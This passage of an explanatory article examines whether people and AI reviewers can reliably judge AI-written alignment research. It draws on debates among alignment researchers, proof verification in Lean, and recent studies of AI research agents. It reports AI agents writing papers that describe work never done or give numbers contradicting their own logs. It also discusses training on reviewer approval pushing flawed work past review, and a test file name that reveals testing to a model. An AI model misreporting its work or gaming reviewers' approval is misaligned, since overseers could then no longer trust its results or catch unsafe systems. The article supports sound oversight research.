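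A made-up example shows how both the proposals and the reviewers matter. Suppose that reviewers accept 80% of sound proposals:

| Proposals that are sound | Flawed proposals accepted | Accepted proposals that are sound |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 89% |
| 10% | 10% | 47% |
| 10% | 1% | 90% |
| 1% | 1% | 45% |

Reviewers who do well with careful human researchers, as in the first row, could do badly with an AI that produces mostly flawed work. Rejecting more of the sound proposals does little harm, since the AI can write others. But the reviewers must accept very few flawed proposals, and training the AI on their approval would tend to make them accept more of them.

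Others accept that evaluation is easier but doubt that the difference is large enough to matter. A researcher can often dismiss a terrible paper within hours, but it may take years to learn whether a decent-looking paper is right or important. Psychologists, for example, built many studies on findings that later failed to replicate. Errors matter less when many projects run in parallel and later work can correct them, but only if researchers find the errors before anyone relies on the flawed results for safety.

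### When a computer can check the work

Christiano thinks that judging work is far easier than producing it in mathematics, but only slightly easier in fields that depend on complicated judgements. He places alignment somewhere in between, with big differences among its branches.

In 2022 Leike gave a theorem-proving system as an example of an AI that would be useful for alignment research and fairly safe, because a program could check its proofs. An extreme case came in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's model Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Alpöge's own account, given in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann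 Hypothesis* (2026), is that he guided the approach until Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

The proof was 17 million lines long. Reading it at one line per second, eight hours a day, would take about 590 days. But it was written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). People only had to check that the formal statement expressed the Riemann hypothesis, which is a much smaller job than reading the whole proof and doesn't require being able to write it.

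With a reliable proof checker, training can't reward a persuasive but wrong proof. It could still reward a correct proof of the wrong statement, which is a serious problem for alignment. Wentworth argues that work in mathematics and physics is easy to judge where researchers have precise definitions of what they study, and that alignment researchers don't yet have such definitions. Christiano thinks that a good definition is also easier to recognise than to invent. But a proof checker can't confirm that a formal definition of "safe" captures what people mean by the word.

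Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, suggests first automating the alignment research that experiments or formal methods can check. AI could do a huge amount of this work, and the results could help people automate the conceptual research safely.

### Alignment questions without a clear test

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute are less optimistic. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) distinguish crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from fuzzy tasks, which do not. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. The researchers worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong.

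Deciding whether a powerful AI is safe involves several such tasks. Developers can't test it in situations where it could do serious harm, so they have to run substitute tests, such as tests of honesty, and judge what the results imply. Physicists eventually abandoned the aether, a substance once thought to carry light, because of experiments and a better theory. But with a dangerous AI, the evidence that developers were mistaken might arrive only after deployment.

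Combining results is also difficult because studies can share a mistaken assumption. Suppose a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and ten studies each test it. A safe model always passes, and an unsafe one passes each test half the time. If the tests are independent, ten passes leave about a 0.1% chance that the model is unsafe. Now suppose the studies share an assumption that has a 10% chance of being wrong, and that if it is wrong, even an unsafe model passes every test. Ten passes then leave about a 9% chance that the model is unsafe. A reader who overlooked the shared assumption would be far too confident, even if every study were honest and competent.

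Bowkis and colleagues expect this problem to be worse when AI does the research, because copies of the same model may share assumptions and blind spots. AI may also make mistakes that people don't think to look for. For example, it might name a test file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model being tested that it is in a test. Bowkis and colleagues argue that these problems could occur, but they did not measure how often reviewers miss such errors.

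### Evidence on judging AI-written research

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified answers and on open-ended tasks. They cite the study by Kirgis and colleagues, which all three co-wrote.

For that study, the researchers gave an AI agent the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions. It had six days and $3,000 to spend on running the model, plus computing time for experiments. The people who wrote the submissions then gave the agent's papers a 2 and a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agent handled the engineering well, but it tested its ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and gave up on its most ambitious ideas too soon.

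The agent also had AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human experts later criticised. Its own reviewing model accepted none of the drafts in about fifteen rounds. The agent mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing its approach. The reviews also listed the most serious faults alongside many minor ones, so the agent treated them all as equally important.

Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI may be better at judging research than at doing it, but both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. The human graders also knew that AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8, which is no longer among the strongest models, although a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems.

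AI reviewers also disagreed with one another. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and the agent gave its recommendations too much weight. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) concludes that this reviewer can't be trusted on its own. Reviews that also considered the files behind a paper revealed three kinds of failure.

Access to an AI agent's records seems to matter a great deal when judging its research. In *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026), scientists at US national laboratories supplied unpublished ideas for following up their own work and listed the conditions a good follow-up paper would have to meet. Nine AI agents wrote 15 papers each. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its records. Someone who read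 only the paper could easily miss either problem. Kirgis and colleagues checked their agents' logs and code and found no significant misrepresentation, so the problem may depend on the model or the task.

A measurable result can also make judging easier. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to discover a training method as good as one from a recent paper that the models had not seen. The agents' best attempts achieved 15% of the human-designed method's improvement. The researchers could measure how well the agents' ideas worked instead of judging how promising they sounded.

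In a much larger experiment, 936 AI agents run by 35 laboratories wrote studies and reviewed one another's work for twelve weeks. Maier (2026) reports in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* that the agents checked work reliably when they ran the code but produced few new ideas. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. These results support the idea that AI is better at checking than at discovering, but most of the experiments involved small language models and had results that code could check. Deciding whether a study matters, or what it implies about a more powerful system, requires a different kind of judgement.

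Most of these studies found AI doing research badly. They provide less evidence about whether reviewers could catch a subtle flaw in otherwise excellent work, which is the situation Leike's plan would eventually create.

### An experiment that could settle the dispute

Leike proposed a randomised trial with planted flaws, like those used to test critic models. A model alters a real answer, and each reviewer sees either the original or the altered version, with or without AI help. Researchers can then measure how well reviewers do, even on tasks too hard for them. An audience member objected that reviewers, or their AI assistants, might learn to recognise tampering instead of errors. Leike agreed that the flaws would have to look natural, which could be difficult.

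Planted flaws may also differ from the flaws that remain after a model is trained for approval. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research projects that finished after the model's training data ended, so that people know how the projects turned out but the model doesn't. They also suggest tasks that experts can judge easily but other people can't.

Researchers could combine these ideas by training an AI to write proposals that non-expert reviewers, helped by critic models, accept. Experts who know how the projects turned out would judge the same proposals, but the researchers would not train the AI on their verdicts. The researchers would also record how long reviewing took and whether the reviewers could have done the work themselves.

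Leike's claim would be much stronger if the experts continued to approve of what the reviewers accepted, even after long training, and if reviewing took far less time than the research. If the reviewers' approval rose while the experts' fell, Wentworth would be right about that kind of work. If the reviewers judged well but needed almost as long as the research itself would take, the advantage would be real but too small to help much.

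The experts in this experiment can judge the proposals because somebody has already finished the research, so even a good result might not carry over to the safety of systems more capable than any yet built.
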